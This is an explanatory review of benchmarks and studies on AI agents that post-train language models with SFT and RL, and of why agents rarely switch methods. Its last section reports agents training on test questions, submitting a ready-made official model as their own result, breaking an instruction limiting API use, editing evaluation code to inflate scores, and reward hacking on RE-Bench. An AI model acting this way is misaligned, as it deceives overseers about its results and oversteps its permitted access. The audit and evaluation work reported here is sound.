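| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 43% | 44% |
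| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 46% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 66% | 63% |

The last two columns agree within about seven points for every agent. A Lite score of 53% and a full score of 27.8 therefore indicate similar ability, even though the first number is almost twice the second. The agreement also suggests that Lite, which needs about a fifth of the GPU time, is good enough for a rough comparison.

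### Training an agent to post-train models

The table includes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, because Gao and colleagues used it for a further experiment. As an agent, it was poor at post-training. It completed at least one training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks and ended with a better model in 11. The experiment tested whether it could learn post-training from recordings of stronger agents.

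They first needed practice tasks. An automatic system went through three years of papers from seven major conferences, along with an existing collection of tests, and looked for datasets that could serve as targets. It found 547 candidates and got 315 of them to run. Gao and colleagues then dropped tests with unstable grading and tests that couldn't separate a small base model from GPT-5-mini by at least 10 points. The remaining 281 tasks make up RSI-Dojo. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems that improve AI systems.)

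Stronger agents then worked on these tasks for up to five hours each, with the written advice described above. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions where the agent showed known bad habits or signs of cheating, or didn't improve the target model. They trained Qwen on the remaining 324 sessions with SFT.

The trained agent scored 29.95 on PostTrainBench, up from 13.08. It completed a training run in all 28 tasks and improved the target model in 26. On Lite, its score rose from 5.8% to 53.3%, matching GPT-5.5. A smaller 9B Qwen model rose from 7.7 to 16.5 on the full benchmark, a few points above the untrained 35B agent.

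Keeping only sessions with both good habits and good results was essential. The 35B agent scored 53.3% on Lite with both filters, 30.7% with the habits filter alone, and 26.1% with the results filter alone. The three function-calling tasks account for more than half of the gap between 53.3% and 30.7%, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

The filtering also left the trained agent few sessions on difficult mathematics to learn from, because agents rarely managed to improve a target model in that area. It scored zero on the AIME tasks in Lite. The sessions contained no distillation from larger models, and the agent was correspondingly weak at creative writing.

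The comparison with GPT-5.5 and the others needs some caution because these tests differed from the official setup. All the agents ran on a weaker GPU and had step-by-step guidance in the scaffold. They also had local copies of datasets that other agents had used in published PostTrainBench runs, so part of the search for data was already done. These differences probably didn't distort the results much, since GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 here and 27.2 on the official leaderboard.

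Gao and colleagues also counted how many of each agent's training iterations improved its result:

| Agent's model | Iterations over 28 tasks | Iterations that improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after training on RSI-Dojo | 175 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 49% |

Even the best of these agents improved its model in less than half of its attempts. GPT-5.4 made about 21 attempts per task, many of them small, such as a LoRA run on a few hundred examples. About four per task helped, slightly more than for DeepSeek, yet GPT-5.4 finished ten points below DeepSeek. Its gains must have been smaller, and with that many attempts, some of them were probably due to noise in the test scores.

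A ten-hour budget has room for only three RL runs of three hours each. At GPT-5.4's success rate, the chance that at least one of the three helps is 47%, and at DeepSeek's it is 86%. Those success rates come almost entirely from SFT, so the chances for RL are probably lower.

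## Running reinforcement learning itself

PostTrainBench lets an agent use any training method. Rank and colleagues went through the training scripts from the benchmark's first release and found that every agent mainly used SFT. Only agents driven by Anthropic's Claude models also used RL, and the only RL method they tried was GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%.

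These agents always ran SFT first and then GRPO, the order DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. Their rewards were simple programs that extracted an answer and checked whether it was correct. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO only on AIME, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, which account for 16 of the 28 tasks, so it tried RL in more than half of the tasks.

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest HumanEval score of any agent, 42.4%, compared with 24.7% for Opus 4.6. But it scored only 25.7% on GSM8K, barely above the base models' 20.4% and far below the 55.9% that GPT-5.2 reached without RL. These scores are averages over tasks with and without a GRPO stage, so we can't tell from them whether RL helped.

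A script that contains GRPO may also never have finished running. Lim and colleagues applied a stricter rule to all kinds of training, counting an experiment only if a command began to change the target model's weights. They found 5,111 such experiments in 900 of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. In the other 438 runs, about a third, the agent never started training.

Newer agents probably still use little RL, although nobody seems to have published counts for them. Gao and colleagues compare how several newer agents trained their models and mention no RL stage. In their worked example on GSM8K, where a program can easily check the answers, the agent improved its model by choosing better datasets, filtering them and continuing SFT at a lower learning rate.

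The labs' own reports add little evidence on whether agents can run reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite scores don't depend on the training method and Google's RE-Bench average leaves out the RL task.

### A benchmark built around RL

Microsoft's Agent^2 RL-Bench, from April 2026, addresses this gap. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks don't test the engineering of interactive RL, because SFT alone does well on them. The benchmark has six tasks on three levels, and each level requires something that the one below doesn't. At the lowest level, the agent can train on a fixed set of problems with a rule-based reward. At the highest, the target model has to act in an environment while the agent's software collects its attempts, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the updated model.

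The agent works in an isolated workspace and submits models to a grading service. An automatic analysis of the logs later reconstructs how the agent reached its best model. Chen and colleagues tested combinations of five agent systems and six underlying models.

Even here, SFT usually worked better. Within the fixed budgets, online RL (RL on attempts the current model has just made) produced the best final model on only one of the six tasks, a household simulation called ALFWorld. On DeepSearchQA, a search-based question-answering task, the gain was 2.75 points, within the noise of the evaluation.

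### From 6% to 93% on household tasks

ALFWorld describes a home in text and gives the target model a chore, such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a shelf. The model writes an action, reads what happened and writes the next one. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on RL for agents, reports 3,827 tasks in six categories.

In Agent^2 RL-Bench, one agent raised the target model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28%. These percentages match 8 and 125 successes in 134 tasks, so luck in the test could explain only a few points of the gain. Chen and colleagues call the agent "RL-only", but its route began with SFT:

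1. The agent gave the target model an SFT warm-up. Without it, about 61% of groups of eight attempts would have been silent, if all tasks were equally hard.

2. The target model then attempted tasks in the simulator, and its attempts earned rewards. Since these rollouts were online, the model practised on the mistakes it was currently making instead of on a fixed set of old recordings.

3. GRPO made the successful attempts more likely, and the updated model went back to the simulator for another round. Progress tends to slow near the end. At a success rate of 93%, about 57% of groups of eight would all succeed, nearly as large a waste as at the start.

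The warm-up matters for human researchers too. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* found that Llama 3.2 models couldn't produce valid attempts during RL, so it trained them on other data first.

*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) shows how much work RL training can involve. Before each update, the target model attempts 16 tasks eight times each, with up to 50 turns per attempt, for a maximum of 6,400 turns. The training ran on four H100s.

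The agent's score compares well with reported results. *TAPO* (2026) reports 72.8% and 77.6% for plain GRPO on ALFWorld, and the best result in the *Depth Before Breadth* comparison is 86%. The target models and preparation may differ, and the SFT warm-up could account for much of the agent's lead. The 87-point gain also covers both SFT and RL, so it doesn't measure what RL added. Still, the result is good evidence that an agent can set up a working multi-turn RL run.

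Whether other agents could repeat this result depends heavily on the model driving them. With the same scaffold, changing the model changed the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. Someone choosing an agent for an RL experiment should therefore test the exact combination of model and scaffold, since a published success with a different model is weak evidence that their combination will work.

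### Tuning a run that already works

*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, examines how language models adjust an RL pipeline, which is a separate skill from building one. The researchers fixed the data, the reward and the use of GRPO, and let the models choose settings such as the learning rate, the maximum answer length, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

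LLMZero begins with a standard recipe. After each run, a proposer model examines the logs and plots of the training curves, diagnoses what is limiting the run, suggests new settings and picks a checkpoint to continue from. Another model checks the current run every 15 minutes and can stop any that seems unlikely to beat the best so far. It stopped 62% of the runs. Each search covers up to 16 runs, arranged in a tree like those AIDE builds for Kaggle, except that each branch is a further stage of training.

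Fang and colleagues compared LLMZero with the standard recipe and with Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a general agent that planned its own work. The target model was a version of Qwen3-4B that could already reason at length.

| Test accuracy (%) | Before RL | Standard recipe | Claude Code agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
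| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

The Claude Code column is the most useful for someone who wants to give an RL run to an ordinary coding agent. The agent beat the standard recipe on all four tasks, although only the music result is far outside the noise of a test with at most 500 questions. LLMZero's lead over the agent is small on every task. LLMZero's models cost $48 in total to run, compared with $3,545 for the agent's, because the agent keeps its whole history in context. But LLMZero used at least 4,159 GPU-hours per task, while the agent used at most 709.

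Fang and colleagues checked the proposer's diagnoses along the best path in each search and found them all correct. Of the 13 settings changes on those paths, 11 improved the validation score. That rate overstates how often the proposer's changes help, because a path with several bad changes would rarely have been the best.

It is also unclear how often the diagnosis is needed. Fang and colleagues applied the sequence of settings that had worked for music theory, unchanged, to the other tasks. It scored 58.3% on general science and 41.3% on chemistry, about the same as a full search, but 36.2% on biomedical questions, worse than the standard recipe. Trying a sequence that worked on another task is therefore a reasonable first step, but someone still has to check how the run responds.

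Changing settings mid-run can produce a better model, but it can make an experiment's results hard to interpret. If an agent tuned the two partial-credit runs separately, the comparison would reflect differences in tuning as well as in rewards. The agent should choose a schedule first and use it for both runs.

### How RL runs fail

Wolfe notes that RL alternates between generating rollouts and updating the model, so a fault in either operation damages the other. LLMZero's logs contain several examples.

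The two operations often share GPUs, so they compete for memory. When Fang and colleagues moved from a 4-billion-parameter target model to one with 8 billion, the standard recipe crashed before its first training step. The recipe let the inference engine use 40% of each GPU's 40GB, or 16GB. The weights alone take about that much at the usual two bytes per parameter, which left no room for the engine's cache of data on tokens it had already processed. LLMZero read the error, raised the engine's share to 60%, split the model across two GPUs and made several smaller fixes. The model then scored 83.6% on music theory, up from 52.6%. Fang and colleagues point out that a person could have made the same repair.

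Unlike a crash, a run in which all the rewards are zero produces no error message. The software keeps running, but the model doesn't improve. Nine of the 19 types of chemistry problem stayed at 0% under every method, mostly because the target model couldn't write valid descriptions of molecules. LLMZero could change only the settings, so it couldn't teach this skill with SFT first. A model that scores zero before training can sometimes still improve, as the target model did on one type of molecule-editing problem, going from 0% to 58.6%. The test before training recorded only the model's single most likely answer, and the varied answers it sampled during RL were presumably sometimes right.

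Entropy collapse is harder to spot. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. RL normally lowers it as the model becomes surer of good answers. If it falls too far, the model writes almost the same answer every time, the answers in each group earn the same reward, and learning stops. In the general-science search, LLMZero doubled the learning rate, then tightened the settings too much after the model drifted. Entropy dropped to about 0.2, compared with a healthy 0.7 to 0.8. The validation score kept rising slightly while the hidden test score fell, so the validation score alone would not have revealed the problem. The proposer detected the low entropy and loosened the settings again, which recovered most of the lost score.

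Answers can also exceed their length limit. In the chemistry search, the share of cut-off answers rose from 3% to 8%, and LLMZero raised the limit from 6,144 to 7,168 tokens. This fault is easy to misdiagnose because the training software calls the share of cut-off answers a "clip ratio", and GRPO has a separate clipping setting that limits how far each update can go. Fang and colleagues found that language models routinely confuse the two, so they explained 12 training metrics in the prompt. Without these explanations, an agent might respond to cut-off answers by changing the size of the updates.

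In other cases the agent causes the problem and the software reports no error. After a good first stage on music theory, LLMZero tightened five settings at once, and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The next successful change reversed most of these adjustments, and accuracy rose to 83.0%. The proposer used the drift and the size of the updates, as well as the score, to make that correction.

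A further experiment measured how much such signals matter. With a 0.6-billion-parameter target model, the full system scored 61.5% on music theory. It scored 49.5% when the models were given only the reward, and a standard GRPO run without any search scored 44.0%. An agent that runs RL should therefore log entropy, drift and the share of cut-off answers from the start, and check them even while the reward is rising.

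The choice of model also mattered here, even though the pipeline was fixed. LLMZero scored 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5. Haiku's score is below the 44.0% achieved with the standard settings. That 4.5-point gap could be chance on a 200-question test, but Haiku brought no measured improvement despite the extra computing.

### Inability or a sensible choice

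Agents may avoid RL because they can't make it work, or because SFT is a better use of ten hours on one GPU. The evidence supports different explanations for different tasks.

PostTrainBench's compute budget leaves little room for RL. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the Claude Code agent needed 488 to 709 GPU-hours for six to nine rounds of training, or at least 54 GPU-hours per round, on a target model of the size used in PostTrainBench. Those experiments used A100s, which are slower than PostTrainBench's H100 but probably not five times slower, so even one round would probably exceed the budget. RL is even less practical on hard tests. The base models solve 1.7% of AIME problems, so about 87% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. SFT is a sensible use of the time there, and Agent^2 RL-Bench supports that choice, since supervised training usually won even on tasks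 designed around RL.

But cheaper RL runs exist, such as the $9 run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the first section, and PostTrainBench allows up to $30 of GPU time per task. GSM8K also looks well suited to RL. The base models solve 20.4% of its problems, so if the problems were equally hard, only about 16% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answers and thus give no training signal. Yet no agent outside the Claude family tried RL on it.

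Many agents also had plenty of time left. GPT-5.3 Codex finished after an average of 1 hour and 39 minutes at high reasoning effort and 53 minutes at medium effort. A shortage of time can't explain why it didn't try a small GRPO run, since it had several hours left and could have kept its SFT model as a fallback.

Habit is a more likely explanation for these cases. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents treat the choice of method as largely settled and put their effort into data and settings. Lack of skill must also play a part, because on Agent^2 RL-Bench's interactive tasks, some models gained almost nothing when driving the same scaffold in which another gained 78 points. Runs in which researchers told the agent to switch to GRPO help separate habit from lack of skill, because the agent didn't choose the method.

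## Changing the method when results stall

Those runs come from a larger study by Lim and colleagues of how agents react when a training plan stops working. After fine-tuning a model five times without progress, the agents nearly always fine-tuned it again, whereas a researcher would probably have tried another method. Lim and colleagues tested several explanations for this.

### Two parts of the gap

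The study labels each training experiment's strategy by its algorithm, data source (curated, self-generated or mixed) and stages, and counts everything else as execution.

If an agent keeps one strategy for a whole run, its distance from the best possible score has two parts:

total gap = (best score with any strategy − best score with the agent's strategy) + (best score with the agent's strategy − agent's score)

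The first part is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose a model could reach 80% on GSM8K with the best method and 65% with SFT alone, and an agent that uses only SFT gets 50%. Both gaps are 15 points. Better tuning can raise the score to at most 65%, and going higher requires another method. Nobody knows the two best scores for a real task, so the equation can help us think about a run, but we can't calculate the gaps from its logs.

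The line between strategy and execution is sometimes odd. Lim and colleagues treat LoRA and full-parameter SFT as different algorithms, so switching to LoRA to save memory counts as a change of strategy, while replacing the entire dataset with a different downloaded one does not.

### 74 changes in 3,557 opportunities

Lim and colleagues studied 1,338 PostTrainBench runs from 20 combinations of model and scaffold. They could identify the algorithm in 4,378 of the 5,111 training experiments, which gave them 3,557 pairs of consecutive experiments. The agent changed strategy in 74 of these pairs (2.1%). It changed the data source in 38, the algorithm in 35 and the stages in one. The 35 algorithm changes came from only 16 runs, and 15 of the changes were returns to SFT.

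The true rate is probably a little higher, because the data source was often unclear from the logs. Among the 1,401 pairs where it was clear, 38 changes of source would still be only 2.7%.

The first training method depended more on the agent than on the task. In runs where the logs showed a first strategy, Claude Code started with full-parameter SFT 72% of the time, while Codex CLI started with LoRA or a similar method 90% of the time. The same difference appeared on every combination of test and target model. The two agents usually run different companies' models, so the cause could be the model or the scaffold.

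Agents seldom changed strategy, even when their results were very poor. On AIME, the models that Codex CLI trained scored 0.9% on average, yet it changed strategy in only 3 of 120 pairs. Claude Code did so in 10.6% of pairs on AIME and never on BFCL, where its models averaged 86%, so it had little reason to.

A low rate of change isn't a fault in itself, because the study doesn't report how often human researchers change methods, and the agents that did change had mixed results. In one run, the target model's win rate in creative writing rose from about 8% to 16.7% after the agent followed SFT with DPO. In another, the same change lowered the score on an outside check from 0.539 to 0.478.

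### How reliable is the execution?

In Lim and colleagues' experiments, 812 of 1,338 runs (61%) trained a model and have a valid final score in the paper's tables. The share is 83% for Codex CLI and 45% for Claude Code. Of the remaining runs, 88 trained a model but have no valid final score, and 438 never launched any training. Those 438 runs are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that agents execute post-training reliably.

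The claim better describes what happens after training starts. The 900 runs that trained a model averaged 5.7 experiments each, and the submitted models beat the base models on every test. Agents often found and fixed their own errors. But "reliable" is too strong a word for someone who wants to start a job in the evening and have a trained model by morning. The logs include some old and weak models, so today's best agents should fail less often.

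The paper also argues that agents have little left to gain from better execution. Its own next experiment suggests otherwise.

### Notes, manuals and a second opinion

Lim and colleagues wanted to know whether agents keep their strategy because they lack experience. They gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three aids. The first was a journal for plans, results and lessons. The second was a library of short guides distilled from 908 documents about RL and fine-tuning software. The third was an evaluator, a separate agent that tested models on request, read their answers and suggested improvements.

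The target model was Qwen3-1.7B, and each run had ten hours on four A800 GPUs. The table shows averages over three runs. On AIME, a problem counts as solved if any of eight answers is right.

| Score (%) | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 48.6% |
| With all three aids | 77.3 | 62.8 | 5.6 | 75.1% |
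| Without the evaluator | 68.2 | 42.6 | 3.3 | 56.8% |
| Official model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 33.3 | 100% |

The aids closed another quarter of the gap to the official model, with the evaluator helping most. About two-thirds of that gain came from HumanEval. Since the agent still rarely changed its strategy, most of the gain must have come from execution, which evidently had plenty of room to improve.

Lim and colleagues examined one run per test and found that the agent followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of 14 reviews and once advised the agent to abandon further SFT. The agent wrote a GRPO script but never launched it, and trained 14 SFT variants instead.

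In the AIME run, the agent was already using GRPO and ignored three suggestions to add a round of SFT first, so avoidance of RL doesn't fully explain the failure to change methods. On the same test, the agent retried one adjustment to the entropy setting three times in a row, aborting each attempt, before it noted in its journal that only one value was stable.

The count of 21 overstates the evidence somewhat, because the agent rejected the same few ideas many times and each repeat counts separately. It is more revealing that the evaluator was also Opus 4.6, so the model could come up with a new strategy but rejected it when it was doing the work itself. One possible reason for the difference is that the evaluator didn't have hours of logs about the current plan in its context.

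### More tokens and an early review

Another explanation is that the agent doesn't think enough. The aided agent used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the unaided one, but most of the benefit came early. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem. Lim and colleagues conclude that extra computation refines the current strategy instead of replacing it. However, they only tracked how tokens accumulated during a run, and did not test the effect of asking the model to reason harder before each decision.

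They also had a person review the plan before training. For AIME, the agent proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer told it to use SFT only as a brief warm-up for the answer format and to spend most of the budget on RL. The agent revised the plan, then checked the base model, found that the model could already produce the format, and sensibly skipped SFT without being told to.

The agent then stuck with GRPO just as rigidly. Its best result came within the first few training runs. Later runs mostly scored zero, but the agent kept adjusting the learning rate and the entropy setting without going back to its best checkpoint or reconsidering the method.

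### Three forked runs

For the most direct test, Lim and colleagues took one finished run per benchmark, all with the three aids, and started a new branch from a checkpoint partway through each run, with a single instruction to switch to a named method. Each branch had the same hardware as the original run and no more time than that run had left at that checkpoint.

On GSM8K, the agent's first round of SFT fixed the answer format. The agent then ran five more rounds with different data and settings and finished at 47.8%. In the new branch, which started after the first round, the agent switched to GRPO, using GSM8K's own training problems and a reward that compared the final numbers, and reached 65.2%.

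On HumanEval, the original run levelled off after several versions of SFT and ended at 52.0%. In the new branch, the agent had the target model write solutions to other programming problems, kept those that passed their tests and fine-tuned on them. It then ran GRPO with unit tests as the reward and reached 62.8%.

AIME was the hardest case because the model had solved no problems after several rounds of SFT. In RL on AIME-level problems, almost every group of sampled answers would have been entirely wrong and given GRPO no learning signal. The agent instead trained on a mixture of GSM8K and competition problems, completing 150 GRPO steps in about three and a half hours. The trained model solved 2 of 30 problems, compared with none in the original run.

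To test whether interrupting the agent was enough to produce these gains, Lim and colleagues made a third branch from each checkpoint, in which they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without suggesting an alternative. The agent kept using SFT every time. On AIME it switched from full-parameter training to LoRA, but only because an unfinished job was still occupying the GPUs.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
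|---|---|---|---|
| Original run (SFT) | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider (kept SFT) | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to RL | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Average of three separate runs with the same aids | 77.3% | 62.8% | 1.7 of 30 |

(The 48.0% comes from 150 problems, and the 1 of 30 from a test with one answer per problem instead of eight.)

In each branch in the third row, the agent received only the name of a method and had to prepare suitable problems, write a reward, get the RL software to run and train within the time limit. It succeeded on all three tests. Inability is therefore a poor explanation when an agent like this one doesn't try GRPO, at least for single-turn problems that a program can check.

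The agent had help from its library, which included guides to monitoring RL runs and diagnosing silent failures. The earlier SFT had also made RL easier by raising GSM8K accuracy from the base model's 10.8% to 48%. If all problems were equally hard, about 40% of groups of eight answers would give no training signal at 10.8% accuracy, compared with fewer than 1% at 48%.

### What the forks leave open

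The evidence that switching produces better models is weaker. There is one fork per benchmark, and Lim and colleagues chose the moment and the new method after seeing how the original run ended, which an agent in the middle of a run can't do. The AIME result is also only two solved problems, which could easily be luck.

Judging by the last row of the table, the forks seem to have rescued runs that were going badly. They don't show that RL takes a model further than good SFT would. The original GSM8K run finished almost 30 points below the average of three other runs with the same aids, and it was still 12 points below that average after the switch to GRPO. On HumanEval, the switch only brought the model up to the average. SFT levelled off at about the same score in another HumanEval run, with 102 or 103 of 164 problems solved (103 is 62.8%), according to the agent's journal. Some of the averaged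 runs may also have used RL.

Sometimes a stalled run needs a repair instead of a new method. In a supplementary run, an agent driven by GLM-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B for AIME, and its first two models solved one and two problems. The agent then found that a configuration file was cutting off every answer at 2,048 tokens. With the limit corrected, each model solved seven. No change of strategy improved AIME results as much, so it makes sense to read some of the model's answers before changing the method.

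All three forks used the same small target model and the same driver, Opus 4.6. Across twelve supplementary runs with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2, all 88 completed training jobs were some form of SFT, although GLM-5.2 added data that the target model had generated. Lim and colleagues tried newer Claude models but left them out of the main experiments because these models produced results that varied too much or trained on test questions.

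### Newer agents with a fixed training method

Two other benchmarks test newer agents but let them train only with LoRA SFT. The agents can't switch to RL, so they can revise only the data and some settings.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives agents five rounds to improve a base model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. In each round, the agent collects data, picks a checkpoint to train from and sees the new scores. The final scores come from questions the agent never sees.

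Claude Code with Opus 5 sometimes recovered from a bad result by returning to an earlier model and changing the training data. In one run, it chose short worked solutions for mathematics because more of them fit into the token budget, and the model's score fell by 20.1 points. The agent went back to the base model and collected long reasoning traces instead. With a seventh as many examples, the score rose above its starting level. In another run, the second round of training lowered the model's medical score. The agent returned to the first round's checkpoint and rebuilt the medical data, which produced the best model of the run.

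Under Lim and colleagues' definition, replacing one downloaded mathematics dataset with another counts as execution. But this replacement was a change of mind in response to evidence, and it decided the result. Their 2.1% figure therefore leaves out some of the revisions that matter.

Other results from the same benchmark also suggest that agents have fixed habits. Wang and colleagues found that two runs by the same agent shared far more datasets than runs by different agents, even when the target models differed. Agents also added fewer new datasets with each round. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent never opened a complete training example before choosing tens of thousands of them. In seven of nine combinations of agent and target model, the last round wasn't the best.

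Wang and colleagues also had a person choose the training examples from what an agent had collected. The person's selection beat the best agent on one of the three target models (39.1 against 32.2, a simple average over the five subjects) and roughly matched it on the other two. The largest difference was in mathematics on that model, where the person's choices scored 65.7 and the agent's scored 34.6.

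In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on six tests, with the agents driven by models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. In the other ten, nothing the agent learned from its results led to a better model. Meng and colleagues also stress that 18 of the 23 runs that continued after their best attempt ended below it. By definition, no later attempt can beat a run's best, so this result is less bad than it sounds, but it does show why an agent should keep its best checkpoint.

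In one of these runs, giving up on the agent too soon would have missed a large improvement. Claude Sonnet 5's first eight attempts on AIME scored 15% or lower, but its ninth model scored 55%. The records aren't enough to identify which change was responsible, but the agent had clearly moved beyond small adjustments. The model it submitted scored 49% in the final test, compared with 30% for the base model.

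In a side experiment, an agent driven by Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 at software engineering. After several failures, it ran a control to check whether training itself was harming the model. It trained for one step on one short example with a negligible learning rate. The resulting model scored 22%, compared with 33% for the untouched model. An almost unchanged model should score about the same, so the gap suggests chance or a fault in the pipeline. The control was good research practice, but the agent then returned to its earlier data and finished at 21%.

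### Newer agents with a free hand

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in a working research codebase. The benchmark then runs the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours. A score of 0.1 means the result is as good as the original code's, and 1 is the best possible value.

The models driving the agents included Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and three GPT-5.6 models. Of 263 classified submissions, 141 changed only things like running time, hyperparameters and checkpoint choice. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss or a new source of supervision. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference.

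The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose with reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest. Without the lowest setting, which only OpenAI's models offered, the share still rose from 39% to 64%. Lim and colleagues had found that extra tokens don't make an agent leave its strategy. Both results could be true if more reasoning effort helps an agent choose a bolder plan at the start, while the agent uses extra tokens later mostly on the plan it already has.

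The RL task had the most dramatic results. Its original code trains a 3-billion-parameter model with multi-turn GRPO to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and the trained model solves 17% of new puzzles. Five submissions from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced models that solved all of them. Chi and colleagues report that these submissions began with imitation learning instead of RL. The agents generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and fine-tuned the model on those moves.

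So newer agents can abandon a method, even when the method is RL and someone else chose it. But the instructions told them to improve the training algorithm, which invites such changes. The classification also compares only the final code with the original, so it can't show whether an agent dropped its initial plan when the results were poor, which is what Lim and colleagues measured.

### Deciding when to switch

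Lim and colleagues propose requiring the agent to decide explicitly after every evaluation whether to continue or switch. They also suggest training agents on pairs of branches like theirs, so that a good switch earns a reward. Their own forks suggest that the first proposal won't be enough for a model like Opus 4.6, which kept SFT whenever they asked it an open question. Users of such an agent should name the alternative in advance and say what result should trigger the switch.

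An experiment on rewards also needs a limit on what the agent may change. In the partial-credit experiment, an agent that replaced GRPO with imitation learning might produce a much better model, as on Sokoban, but it would no longer be comparing two rewards. The instructions could instead tell the agent to add the same short round of SFT to both runs if more than 80% of groups still give no learning signal after 50 steps, and then to restart both from the new checkpoint.

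## Checking that a reported gain is real

An agent may report a higher score after breaking a rule that the score's validity depends on, for example by training on the test questions. A reviewer can often find this by reading the agent's code, data and logs, but reading won't reveal whether a gain came from chance. Checking for that requires more test questions or repeated runs.

### The PostTrainBench audit

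Rank and colleagues report that PostTrainBench's judge model raised 23 contamination flags across five of the newly added agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, or one for every seven runs. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Agents most often loaded the test questions and trained on them. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions ten times and wrote in a code comment that it was repeating them to overfit to GPQA. Other agents copied individual test questions into their training data. Some examined the questions the target model got wrong and wrote new training examples to address those failures. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval.

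Some of this could be honest error. An agent may not know where the questions in a public dataset came from, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that the "train" portion of the function-calling data was really the test set. Writing training examples to target known weaknesses is a grey area, since the judge's instructions allow agents to look at test questions as long as they don't train on them. In all these cases, the score probably overstates how well the model would do on new questions.

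Opus 4.6's low HumanEval average of 24.7% probably reflects rule-breaking more than poor training. It had 12 runs on HumanEval, three per target model, and eight of its 12 flags were on these runs. It never contaminated a run with SmolLM3, so if each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge rejected eight of its nine runs with the other models. If each rejected run counted as about 13%, the base models' average, the four accepted runs averaged about 48%.

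The agent with the highest score also broke the rules most often, which Rank and colleagues see as a link between capability and rule-breaking. The link is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

### A ready-made model and a forgotten rule

After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own instruction-tuned version as its final model. The agent wrote in the script that all its fine-tuning had produced garbage, so it would use the official model instead, but someone who looked only at the score would have thought the training was a great success.

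In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training Qwen3-4B for creative writing. That test uses a judge model, so the agent had an OpenAI API key and was told to use it only for the evaluation script. About two and a half hours in, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the API and switched to open datasets. After several more training rounds, the model was producing garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent generated training data with the API anyway, without mentioning the rule again.

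Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. If so, a single instruction at the start isn't enough for a long run. The user could repeat the rule, but it is safer to keep the key on a separate server that accepts only evaluation requests.

Clear instructions help. In early tests with simpler prompts, one agent changed the evaluation software to inflate its scores. In a later run, Claude noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen model was good at function calling, reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

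### RE-Bench and the newer agents

METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with under 1% on the broader HCAST tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents there can see the whole scoring function. An agent that runs an RL experiment usually has the same access, because it writes the reward itself.

A year later, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For example, suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 10. Its success rate is 80% if the cheated tasks count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 75% if they are excluded.

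PostTrainBench's later versions are stricter, and the API check in version 1.2 closes a gap in the original judge's instructions. It is unclear whether agents now break the rules less often. There seems to be no count of flags for the new versions to compare with the 23 from March, and the higher scores don't show whether rule-breaking has fallen.

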